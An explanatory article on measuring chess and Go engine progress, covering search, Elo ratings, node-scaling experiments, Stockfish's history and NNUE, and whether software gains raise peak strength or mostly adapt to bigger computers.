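# Computer chess and Go engines as evidence on whether better software raises peak performance

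## How engine strength and software gains are measured

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses moves in chess, and a Go engine does the same in Go. Hobbyists and researchers have played chess engines against one another and published ratings since the 1980s, and many of the old programs still run on new machines. So anyone can compare a program from the 1990s with one from this decade, using the same processor and thinking time for both, to see how much the software change alone improved play.

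New software that reaches an old level of play with less computing power may or may not also be able to play at a level the old software would never reach. In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sought evidence on this question in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, an essay that offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment on old and new engines. He wanted to know how easily people can improve software in general, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

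### How an engine picks a move

Most chess engines work by search. The engine builds a tree of possible continuations by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. Except in simple endings, it cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation, a function that turns a position into a score (high if White stands better, low if Black does). Then it works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks the move with the best score for itself, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. Programmers call this minimax.

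Searching deeper is hard because the tree of possible moves grows exponentially with depth, as a tutorial on the chess site Lichess explains. A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, so a search six half-moves deep covers nearly two billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning removes most of them without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found one move that guarantees White a small advantage. It turns to a second move, and the first reply it tries for Black wins a knight. The second move is therefore worse than the first, whatever Black's other replies, so the engine rejects it without examining them. If the engine happens to try the best move first at every position, it examines fewer than 90,000 positions instead of nearly two billion.

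Modern engines also prune by guessing which moves are unlikely to be good. *General terms*, the glossary for Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, describes several such methods. One is to search moves that look unpromising to a smaller depth than the rest. Another is to ignore quiet moves in positions that already look bad by some margin. Either can make the engine miss the best move, but programmers accept the risk because the time saved lets the engine search more important lines to a greater depth.

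Engine software can improve by searching more positions per second, by searching fewer unnecessary positions through better move ordering and pruning, or by evaluating each position more accurately. Each kind of improvement may add a different amount of playing strength on a small computer than on a large one.

### Nodes and clocks

A node is one position examined during the search, and nodes per move measure how much work an engine does. This measure works well within a single program, where twice the nodes means roughly twice the computation, but it is less reliable between programs. For example, Stockfish's older evaluation, which experts wrote by hand, ran slightly faster than the neural network that replaced it, so searching a thousand nodes took less processor time with the older evaluation. A fair comparison of different programs has to count processor time or operations.

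Testers usually limit how much computation an engine can do by setting time limits, which vary widely. Stockfish developers test changes in games of 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The volunteers of CCRL, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, allow 15 minutes for every 40 moves. For *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, testers gave engines two hours for the first 40 moves. In a 60-move game, the fast Stockfish test allows about a quarter of a second per move, while the Swedish list allows three minutes, more than 600 times as long, before any difference in hardware.

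CCRL's volunteers test engines on different machines, so they adjust the time limits to match a particular Intel reference processor. Each tester runs a benchmark to compare their machine's speed with the reference, then allows more time if it is slower or less if it is faster. Under an earlier version of the rules, the reference machine finished the benchmark in 48 seconds and played 40 moves in 40 minutes, so a tester whose machine needed 55 seconds would allow 46 minutes. This adjustment is meant to let an engine running on one processor search a comparable number of nodes on any tester's machine. The testers also prevent engines from calculating during the opponent's turn, switch off learning between games, and make both engines in a match use the same general opening book. Together, these rules remove most of the advantage of a faster computer, so the ratings mostly reflect the software.

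### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players, turns results into a scale of strength. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. Solving the formula for the rating difference D gives D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)), where E is the match score.

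The Elo formula uses only the difference D between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same, so someone has to choose where the scale sits. The Swedish testers shifted their scale several times, which changed the engines' ratings but not how well they played. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, they lowered their list by about 70 points in 1989, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top ratings looked too high compared with human ratings.

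One cannot measure progress by comparing one engine's rating on one list with another engine's rating on a different list. Fruit 2.2.1, a strong program of the mid-2000s, was rated 2842 on the Swedish list in November 2006 and 2776 on the CEGT list in January 2007, a difference of 66 points for the same program. Applying a fixed correction between the lists would not solve the problem, because they differ in time controls, hardware, opponents, opening books and the statistical treatment of draws, and these differences change the gaps between engines as well as the overall level. For example, an engine that benefits unusually from long thinking will have a higher relative rating on a list with slower games.

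Measuring a software gain properly requires rating both programs in one pool under the same conditions. Including unrelated opponents also helps, since matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the gap in strength.

### Two measures and three shapes

R(C, s) is the rating that software s reaches with playing compute C, the computation an engine uses to choose its moves during a game. Plotting R against C, with each step along the horizontal axis doubling C, gives a separate curve for each program, such as an old program s₁ and a new program s₂.

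The horizontal gap between the curves is the fixed-strength saving, which is the compute the old program needs to reach a given rating r divided by the compute the new program needs. A saving of 10 means that the new program plays at level r with a tenth of the compute. The vertical gap, R(C, s₂) − R(C, s₁), is the fixed-hardware gain, which is the Elo that the new software adds at the same compute.

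The hardware saving from better software depends on the level of play at which it is measured, so the same two engines can give different rates of software progress. In a hypothetical example from Christiano's essay, a new engine might beat the old one with only 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one. The saving would then be a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new level.

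Peak strength is the highest rating achievable with the largest compute budget in practical use at a given time. How it changes depends on where the two curves lie relative to each other.

The new curve may be the old one shifted sideways, so that R(C, s₂) = R(kC, s₁) for some constant k. The new software then has the same effect as a k-fold increase in hardware, and the fixed-strength saving is k at every rating. Peak strength on the largest available computer rises, but the old software could reach the same strength on a computer k times larger.

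The new curve may instead level off higher, so that the old program flattens out near some rating L while the new one keeps improving past it. As the target rating approaches L, the compute saved at fixed strength grows without limit. Above L the saving is undefined, because no amount of compute gets the old program there. This is the only one of the three shapes in which better software reaches a strength that more hardware could not.

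In the last case, the curves meet at large C. The new program wins easily on a small machine, but its advantage shrinks as both programs get more compute, until the saving falls to 1 and the fixed-hardware gain falls to zero. If the curves meet within the range of compute that people actually use, the new software reduces the compute needed for strong play but doesn't raise peak strength.

Chess is a finite game, so an engine that searched every line to its end would play perfectly, however crude its evaluation. The strength curves of all such engines therefore meet eventually. But nobody will ever have a computer powerful enough for that search, so the claim of a higher plateau should cover any amount of computing power that someone might plausibly assemble.

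### The Houdini 3 doubling test

Kai Laskos measured one such curve in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. He played Houdini 3, one of the top engines of the early 2010s, against itself, allowing one copy twice as many nodes per move as the other. He then raised both budgets and repeated the match. His first post had eleven rows of results, and he later added two more, the last of which took three days to play.

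| Nodes per move | Games | Draws | Score of the larger budget | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k vs 2k | 5,000 | 16% | 85.1% | 303 |
| 8k vs 4k | 5,000 | 18% | 83.4% | 280 |
| 16k vs 8k | 5,000 | 23% | 79.6% | 237 |
| 32k vs 16k | 4,999 | 27% | 76.8% | 208 |
| 64k vs 32k | 4,997 | 33% | 73.7% | 179 |
| 128k vs 64k | 4,995 | 38% | 71.1% | 156 |
| 256k vs 128k | 1,998 | 43% | 68.5% | 136 |
| 512k vs 256k | 1,996 | 47% | 68.4% | 134 |
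| 1,024k vs 512k | 1,999 | 51% | 66.0% | 115 |
| 2,048k vs 1,024k | 999 | 57% | 63.1% | 93 |
| 4,096k vs 2,048k | 999 | 61% | 61.1% | 79 |
| 8,192k vs 4,096k | 1,000 | 64% | 61.0% | 78 |
| 16,384k vs 8,192k | 1,000 | 67% | 59.7% | 68 |

In the first row, the copy with 4,000 nodes won 3,862 games, drew 786 and lost 352. It scored 4,255 points out of 5,000, or 85.1%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 303 Elo under the Elo formula. The gain per doubling, shown in the last column, falls by more than three quarters from the top of the table to the bottom.

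Suppose a new version of Houdini plays exactly as well as the old one with a quarter of the nodes. This is the sideways shift with k = 4, and the fixed-strength saving is fourfold everywhere. At 2,000 nodes per move, the new version plays like the old one at 8,000, so it gains 303 + 280 = 583 Elo, for an expected score of about 97%. At 1,024,000 nodes, the gain is 93 + 79 = 172 Elo, for an expected score of 73%. At the top of the table, it is 78 + 68 = 146 Elo.

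The software did not change between those three figures. Laskos likewise noticed that two engines that scale equally well draw closer in rating as both get more time. A shrinking Elo lead by itself therefore cannot show that an improvement has stopped working at large budgets, since both the sideways shift and the meeting curves produce one. To distinguish them, a tester has to measure the horizontal gap, which is how much extra compute the old program needs to match the new one.

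With about a thousand games, chance alone can move a row's figure by about a dozen points either way, so the difference between 79 and 68 may not be real. Adding rows together also assumes that a direct match at four times the nodes would give the sum of two doublings. Uri Blass, a regular on the forum, suspected the result would be lower, while Laskos expected it to be slightly higher, if it differed at all. Their disagreement hardly affects a comparison as lopsided as 583 against 172.

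Laskos's thirteen doublings are plenty for measuring the slope of the curve, but they are weak evidence of where it levels off, and the height of that plateau is what separates the second shape from the other two. To estimate how strong Houdini 3 would be with unlimited time, Laskos fitted a formula to his data and added up the gains from all further doublings. With eleven rows of data he got a rating of 4877 on CCRL's scale, about 1,700 points above the engine's actual rating, and with thirteen rows he got 4810. Another forum member used a simpler rule of thumb that Laskos had derived from the same matches and got between 4541 and 4593. Laskos replied that the simpler rule breaks down at very large node counts, which is fair, but he had no data at those node counts to support his own formula either.

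Houdini's curve does not hold for every engine. In *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, Blass cited results in which Stockfish gained only 40 Elo from going from 100 to 200 nodes per move, but 286 from going from 6,250 to 12,500. After that the gain per doubling fell, reaching about 28 Elo between 51 and 102 million nodes, though that figure comes from only 100 games. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compared Stockfish with the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero over more than 110,000 games and also found that gains shrank until the curve was almost flat. Chess programmers long used 70 Elo per doubling as a rule of thumb, but by March 2026 Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, put the figure for top engines at almost zero. Anyone who converts Elo into hardware at a constant rate should therefore state which engine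 the rate came from and how much computation per move it was measured at.

### Compute spent before the game

The discussion so far has counted only playing compute. Engines also depend on training compute, the computation used beforehand to produce a neural network or tune parameters. R(C, s) includes training compute in s without showing it separately.

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned by playing test games. That August the developers added NNUE, a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor, to evaluate positions inside a conventional chess search. According to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*, they trained it on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. The network thus condenses the results of many earlier searches into a function that is quick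 to compute. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation, the handwritten evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker, and the developers deleted it in August 2023.

Those 250 points are a real gain on fixed hardware, since the engine played better on the same processor at the same clock speed. But the hardware was fixed only during the game, so the comparison leaves out any computing done beforehand. A commenter on Christiano's essay gave a more extreme example from Go. KataGo, an open-source Go engine built on a trained network, reportedly holds a rank of 5 dan on an online Go server while running on a single processor core with only one playout per move, which is almost no search. The commenter said older Go engines could not reach that rank on large computing clusters. The reduction in compute used during play is very large, but a good part of it comes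 from work that other machines did in advance to train the network.

Christiano proposed leaving such knowledge out of the comparison if producing it took more compute than the old engine's programmers could have afforded, and otherwise at least measuring its influence. He was concerned that counting it would overstate what human research and development had achieved. The trained network counts in full if the question is only how well a given computer can play today.

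## The view that better software raised the strongest play

On the same computer, a current chess program easily beats one from twenty years ago. Many people in computer chess conclude that better software raised the strongest play anyone could achieve, as well as reducing the computation needed to reach a given level. They rely on rating lists that go back to the 1980s and on the record of Stockfish, whose developers test each release against earlier ones.

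### Three long rating lists

The Swedish list, usually called SSDF after the association's Swedish initials, goes back furthest, to 2 MHz machines from 1984. Its testers had recorded 155,019 games by 397 computers when *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an essay prompted by Christiano's question, described the list. Every few years the testers adopt a faster machine for new programs, while many older entries still reflect play on the old one.

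Between 1985 and 2007 the top SSDF rating rose smoothly by about 50 Elo a year, or about 1,100 Elo in total. A player rated 1,100 Elo below an opponent should score about 2 points in 1,000 games. But the 2007 leader also ran on a far faster processor than the 1985 leader, so the gain reflects both better software and better hardware.

CCRL's testers scale their time limits to a reference machine, so a faster computer does not raise an engine's rating. From 2007 the reference was a 2.4 GHz AMD Athlon. For blitz games it later became an Intel i7-4770k, and testers measure their computers' speed with Stockfish 10, according to Ferdy in *CCRL Blitz conditions*. Testers at CEGT, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament, publish a list for games at 40 moves in four minutes. They instead kept their hardware unchanged through 2008, when the top ratings jumped.

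A rise on CCRL or CEGT is therefore better evidence about software, but the archived versions of both lists only start in 2006, and the testers have sometimes changed their methods. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on the CEGT list lost about 200 points at once, although the programs had not become worse.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to separate the effects of software and hardware on chess ratings. She estimated how much of the overall rise in ratings faster hardware would have produced and credited the rest to software. She concluded that chess programs had improved by around 50 Elo a year over four decades and that hardware could account for roughly half of this.

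The estimate of the hardware share is shaky, as Grace acknowledged. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. Each extra level of depth added about 200 Elo between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above 2000. David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. Together these figures imply about 77 Elo per doubling of speed. Chess forums used 60, and Grace estimated only 0 to 30 from a hardware change at SSDF.

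Suppose, for illustration, that processor speed doubled every two years. Hardware would then have contributed about 39 of the 50 Elo gained each year on the first figure, 30 on the second and at most 15 on the third. Software would account for the rest, from about a fifth of the progress to more than two thirds.

Levy and Newborn argued that each level of search depth gained from faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 came with 200 rating points. Software would then have contributed almost nothing, which Grace found implausible. She cited CCRL's comparisons of engines on equivalent hardware, in which Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. By 2013, Komodo was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1 with the same number of processors.

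The 2008 jump shows why the Swedish SSDF rating list is hard to interpret. That year the testers moved from a 1.2 GHz Athlon to a 2.4 GHz machine with four cores and a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. Someone using only the SSDF list could credit the whole jump to the new computer.

Grace separated the effect of the new hardware from that of the new Rybka version by comparing SSDF with other rating lists. CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded large jumps when Deep Rybka 3 appeared. The average SSDF program gained 120 points from the new machine, and the SSDF jump was larger than theirs by about that much. So the new hardware accounts for about 120 points of the SSDF jump, and the new version of Rybka accounts for the rest.

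AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, part of a study of sudden technological progress, examined the SSDF record from 1984 to 2018. The researchers fitted a straight line to the top rating at the end of each year and looked for jumps ahead of that trend. They found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the trend rate. The largest notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years, and they followed Grace in attributing it partly to the new test hardware.

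A steady trend in the SSDF record could come from programmers' continued improvements, but it could also come from steady growth in computing power with modest help from software. The Rybka comparisons are stronger evidence because the hardware stayed the same, though they cover only a few years.

Grace also noticed that the lists showed hardly any progress between the 2008 jump and 2013. Stockfish's later record shows that chess software was not close to its limit in 2013, though someone reading her charts that year might have thought it was.

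### Stockfish against its earlier versions

Stockfish has had open code and regular releases for more than a decade, so testers can run a long series of versions on one machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared version 3, from 2013, with version 13, from 2021. In the Stockfish project's own tests, the newer version was 631 Elo stronger. On the CCRL list, where both versions had faced many other engines, the gap was 379 Elo.

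A 631-point lead means an expected score of 97%, while a 379-point lead means 90%. The essay's author concluded that self-testing inflates scores. He separately tested how much of the gap the old version could close with extra computing time.

Self-testing has this effect because two versions of the same engine share most of their code, so they evaluate most positions alike and have many of the same weaknesses. If both misjudge fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely behind a solid defence, neither can exploit the other's mistakes, and such errors rarely decide a game between them. The differences that remain mostly favour the newer version, because developers keep changes that score well against its predecessor.

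An unrelated engine may handle fortresses correctly and draw with both versions. The newer version's improvements in other areas do not help it in those games. The gap between the two versions' results is therefore smaller against a varied set of opponents than in their direct match.

Some of the 252-point difference probably has other causes. CCRL's main list uses slower games than Stockfish's development tests, and longer thinking time tends to narrow the rating gap between two engines, as the Houdini matches showed. The CCRL figure is still the better measure of strength against opponents in general. Even so, 379 points in eight years is about 47 a year, close to the 50 a year that the Swedish list recorded earlier with new software and hardware combined.

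The Stockfish project's announcements extend the record to September 2026. When version 14 came out in July 2021, the developers said it was at least 400 Elo stronger than version 7, a top engine of 2016. That is a gain of about 80 Elo a year. The table compares their figures for several releases with ratings from Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent site that tests on an Intel i5-7500T desktop processor and gives each version three ratings. The figure for version 12 comes from Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

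| Release | Date | Compared with | Gain in the project's tests | Gains in the three Computer Chess Index ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | 10 | 50 | 29, 61, 47 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 11 | about 130 | 168, 105, 90 |
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 15 | up to 50 | 54, 2, 22 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 16 | up to 46 | 7, 10, 17 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 17 | up to 46 | 31, 10, 27 |
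| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | 18 | up to 44 | – |

The newest figure comes from the Stockfish 19 announcement, which gives neither the time limit nor the number of games. The project's usual practice gives some idea of the conditions. In August 2020, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, the project played 40,000 games in each test of progress since the last release. Engines had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move on a single core, and 30 seconds plus 0.3 seconds per move on eight cores.

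Adding the project's figures from version 15 to version 19 gives at most 186 Elo in a little under four and a half years, or about 42 a year, roughly half the earlier pace. All three independent ratings also rose from version 15 to version 18, but by less. They gained 92, 22 and 66 points, while the project's figures for the same versions add up to as much as 142.

People have predicted the end of this progress before. In late 2025, a participant in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Uski and Pohl, 2025) feared that Stockfish would stall again once its developers had finished optimising a new type of network input. Version 18, released in January 2026, used that input, and version 19 followed about seven months later and was up to 44 Elo stronger.

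*PAWN* (2026), a paper on how neural networks value chess pieces, gives ratings of about 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. With a gap of 945 points, the original would score less than half a point on average in a 100-game match against Stockfish 18. The two ratings come from different sources, though, so the exact gap is less reliable than results from versions rated in a single pool.

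### What changed in the search

Part of the improvement came from searching more selectively. In null-move pruning, for example, the engine searches a position as if the side to move had passed. If that side still scores very well, the engine stops searching the line, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good as passing.

In 2018 Joost VandeVondele, a Stockfish maintainer, measured how much such techniques add to the engine's strength by disabling them one at a time and running 60,000 fast games for each. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* records the results, which had a statistical error of about 1.8 Elo. Disabling singular extensions lowered Stockfish's strength by about 60 Elo. This technique makes the engine search a move more deeply when it looks clearly better than every alternative, since the whole line depends on that move being sound. Disabling razoring,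 which cuts short the search of positions that already look hopeless, lowered Stockfish's strength by only about 2 Elo.

These numbers do not add up to the engine's total strength, because the techniques interact and one can partly replace another, but they do show that the improvements programmers found varied widely in size. Engine authors also shared their improvements. Robert Houdart credited the open-source engines Stockfish and IPPOLIT with many of the ideas that made his own engine, Houdini, strong.

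Small improvements are useful only if programmers can tell them from noise. An engine that is 2 Elo stronger than its predecessor has an expected score of 50.3% against it. Over 60,000 games that is about 170 points above an even score, but over a few hundred games the difference would be undetectable. Stockfish's developers use Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, to play the tens of thousands of games needed. Anyone can propose a change, and the developers adopt it if it passes.

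The same network automatically tunes the many numerical constants in a search, such as how bad a position must look before the engine stops examining it. The tuning program makes small random changes to many constants at once, plays versions with opposite changes against each other, and moves the constants towards those of the version that scored better. It repeats this many times, so programmers can find that a threshold of 214 works better than 200 without knowing why.

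In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Laskos credited testing frameworks of this kind with much of the progress among top engines. He thought that only the rise from Rybka 1 to Rybka 3 had matched Stockfish's pace. Stockfish's developers have kept refining its search since NNUE arrived. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 corrects its evaluations during a search using patterns it has already found in that search.

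### How NNUE evaluates a position

The largest single change of recent years was NNUE, a way of evaluating positions that comes from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 2018 the leading shogi programs scored a position by adding up learned weights for the relative placement of three pieces at a time. This was fast, but a given arrangement always received the same weight. Nasu (2018) pointed out in *EUNN* that an arrangement can be valuable in one situation and useless in another, which a simple sum cannot express.

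A neural network can express this, but the large networks of the time were too slow for a conventional search on an ordinary processor. Yu Nasu designed a small network that keeps most of the speed of the sum. The description below covers the first version in Stockfish and follows *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of a chess programming wiki.

The network's inputs are yes-or-no facts about the position. Each combines the square of one king with the type, colour and square of one other piece, for example "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". The king's square matters because the same knight can be a vital defender or irrelevant depending on where the king is. With 64 king squares, 10 kinds of non-king piece and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 combinations. A leftover from shogi adds 64 more, for a total of 41,024. The network has one such set of inputs for White's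 king and another for Black's.

Almost all the inputs are zero, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings and so at most 30 inputs in each set are on. Each input has a column of 256 learned weights. To compute the first layer for one king, the engine adds the columns of the inputs that are on to a fixed starting column. This gives 256 numbers that summarise the position relative to that king.

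The engine rarely has to compute this sum from scratch. When a knight moves from one square to another, one input in each set switches off and another switches on. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives an example in which input 42 switches off and input 55 switches on. If r is the old list of 256 numbers and w₄₂ and w₅₅ are the columns of weights for the two inputs, the new list is

r′ = r − w₄₂ + w₅₅.

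With all 30 non-king pieces on the board, adding up every column for both kings takes 15,360 additions. Updating the sums after a quiet move takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. A capture also requires subtracting the captured piece's column. A king move takes more work because every input in that king's set depends on its square, so the engine has to rebuild the list. Most moves in a search are not king moves, so the average update takes little computation. This shortcut is the "updatable" part of the network's full name, efficiently updatable neural network.

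The engine then joins the two lists into 512 numbers, with the list for the side to move first, and limits each number to a fixed range. The 512 numbers feed a layer of 32 units, which feeds another layer of 32, which produces the score. These later layers let the value of one feature depend on others, as Nasu wanted. The engine recomputes them for every position, but they contain only about 17,000 weights, compared with about 10.5 million in the first layer. The weights are small whole numbers, so an ordinary processor can multiply many of them at once.

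Nasu sized the network so that his shogi program would search as many positions per second as it had with the old evaluation. In chess, the network initially slowed the search. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that Stockfish with NNUE could examine more than 50 million positions per second, half as many as before.

The engine still became stronger because each evaluation was much better. The network had learned from the results of earlier searches, so its estimate where a new search stops already includes some of what searching further would have found. *Chess AI* (2021) therefore calls the network a "search depth multiplier". A better evaluation also helps the engine decide which lines to abandon, so it searches fewer nodes in poor ones.

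When the Stockfish developers introduced NNUE in August 2020, they played the NNUE version against the handwritten evaluation for 60,000 games, with one processor thread each and 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. The NNUE version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a gain of 92.8 Elo with a margin of error of 2.1. In a second test of 40,000 games, with eight threads each and 20 seconds plus 0.2 seconds per move, the gain was 89.5 Elo. Both engines had the same time limits, so these results measure the net effect of NNUE's better evaluation and slower search.

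Halving the nodes should by itself have weakened the engine. If a doubling was worth 70 Elo, the old rule of thumb, the network made up for that loss and added about 90 points, so its advantage with equal nodes would have been around 160 points. The tests include only the compute used in play, not the work of training the network, and neither shows how the gain would change in much longer games.

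Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote a leading shogi engine, had predicted about a year earlier that NNUE could add around 100 points to Stockfish. Later changes raised the gain above 100. In the same month, a developer added about 20 Elo by making Stockfish use the network only when material was roughly equal and the faster handwritten evaluation otherwise. For version 14, the developers enlarged the network and trained it partly on positions that Leela Chess Zero had evaluated. They gave it new inputs for threatened pieces in version 18 and for pairs of pawns in version 19.

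### From the strongest engine to peak strength

People who think better software raised the strongest play point out that Stockfish was already a top engine when programmers added these improvements. If they had spent those years making weaker programs more efficient instead, the highest level of play would have stayed where it was.

Stockfish also competes on very large computers. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports that in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), each engine that runs on ordinary processors can use up to 512 threads, while Leela Chess Zero runs on a server with eight high-end graphics cards. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Stockfish beat Reckless in the early 2026 final with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.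 It had beaten Leela in each of the previous five finals.

Supporters of this view also cite a match that a member posted in the forum debate *The future of computer chess* (Czub, syzygy and Kaan, 2025). Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, played a version of Stockfish from April 2020, before Stockfish adopted NNUE. Both ran on a single core of the same 2020 computer. Stockfish won overwhelmingly, even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much time.

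The forum member syzygy estimated that the speed of a single core had risen less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020. If so, Fruit had a hundred times the advantage that fifteen years of faster cores would have given it, and it still lost badly. Christopher Whittington, another member, objected that fast machines and large memories had made the newer software possible. Syzygy agreed that hardware had helped, since programmers needed it to test changes over many fast games, but saw no reason to deny that the software itself had improved.

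On this view, the best play on TCEC's machines is close to peak strength, because they provide close to the largest compute budget in practical use for chess. Stockfish 8 or Stockfish 11 could run on those machines today with the same threads and clock as the current version. If the current version would beat them there, its software has raised the peak, because the hardware is the same.

Stockfish has kept winning on TCEC's machines while its rivals improved, so its own improvements likely still work there. Those who hold this view infer that at least part of the gain on small machines is also a gain at the peak. Neither the finals nor Stockfish's release tests measure how many points a new version adds with a full tournament's computation, because its opponents in the finals are other teams' current engines and the release tests use far less computation than a TCEC game.

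## The view that much of the gain was adaptation to larger computers

Some methods help a chess program on a fast computer but not on a slow one. Part of the apparent improvement in chess software may therefore be adaptation to larger computers, meaning changes that help only, or mostly, with more computing power than earlier programmers had. People who stress adaptation accept that Stockfish easily beats its predecessors on today's machines, but they doubt that its methods would have helped a programmer in the 1990s nearly as much.

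Christiano came to this question in July 2021 through a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* divides progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public information was enough to separate hardware gains from software gains, but not to show how much of the software gain was adaptation. The difference matters for predicting what a large increase in research effort would achieve. More programmers working on the same computers could still find better software, but they would have no bigger computers to adapt it to. Forecasts of how much extra research effort alone would speed up AI progress should therefore also exclude gains from adaptation.

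### Methods that need a newer machine

A chessboard has 64 squares, so a program can record where the white rooks stand as a 64-digit binary number, called a bitboard, with one digit per square. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, programmers had discussed the idea since the late 1950s, but it became the dominant method only when 64-bit processors arrived. A 64-bit processor handles the whole board in one operation, while a 32-bit processor has to work on it in two halves. The 64-bit processor can update a rook's range along a row in two machine cycles.

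Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, gave other examples in the forum thread *stockfish 10 vs. Mephisto III S Glasgow* (Ovyron and Czub, 2019). His earlier program, Cray Blitz, depended on a Cray supercomputer's ability to process many numbers at once, and it ran terribly on a PC. He said he would probably throw out two thirds or more of what Crafty does if he redesigned it for a Motorola 68030, a processor of the late 1980s. He argued that faster hardware lets an engine do more evaluation at each position without losing search depth.

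### Christiano's two matches

Christiano proposed two matches between a leading old engine and a leading new one. In the first, the old engine plays on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute the old engine needs to beat it. Each match measures how much compute the new software saves at a fixed strength, the first at the old level of play and the second at the new.

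A method that works only on a large computer cannot help an engine limited to a fraction of the computation available in 1995. Any advantage the new engine has in the first match therefore comes from absolute improvement, meaning ideas that programmers in 1995 could have used on their own machines if they had known them. The reduction in computation in the second match also includes adaptation to larger computers. If the new engine needed 100 times less computation in the first match and 10,000 times less in the second, as in Christiano's hypothetical example, adaptation would account for the extra factor of 100.

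He suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer chess championship as the old engine. For the small compute budget, he wanted whichever modern engine plays best on tiny computers, with no more memory than the old machine had. He pointed out that the first match would still understate software progress to the extent that people had stopped developing engines for small machines.

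He wanted to exclude computer-made knowledge, including opening books (stored lists of good opening moves), endgame tables (which give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left) and learned heuristics. An engine using these aids on the old machine would benefit from computation done on later hardware, and the match result would make that benefit look like better programming.

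Opening books and endgame tables probably make little difference. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* puts the gain from the largest endgame tables, which fill 140 terabytes, at about 50 Elo and describes the effect of opening books as small. Learned evaluations matter far more. A tester can avoid most of the problem by choosing a version of Stockfish from before NNUE, but not all of it, because developers also used massive testing to set the weights in handwritten evaluations.

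### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

The LessWrong forum user hippke, who wrote that benchmarking essay, had already run something close to the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he took Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a handwritten evaluation, and limited the number of nodes it could search. He simulated 10,000 matches between the engine and opponents that included slower copies of itself and older engines, which he used to calibrate the ratings. He then converted the node counts into processor speeds, and the speeds into years.

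When Stockfish 8 was slowed to 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2850, the same as that of the world champion Garry Kasparov. An Intel 486 running at 100 MHz, which went on sale in 1994, executes about 70 million. From this, hippke concluded that a desktop computer running later software could have beaten Kasparov in 1994. IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, to beat him in 1997.

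Forum members had tried something similar in *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz* (Paloma, syzygy and colleagues, 2016). One of them played a 2016 Stockfish against Zappa 1.1, an engine with a CCRL rating of 2604, giving Stockfish 1/2400 of its normal thinking time to imitate a 486 at 33 MHz. Stockfish scored 27.5 points out of 40, which implies a rating of 2722, give or take 90. Since hippke's 486 was three times as fast, the two results agree reasonably well.

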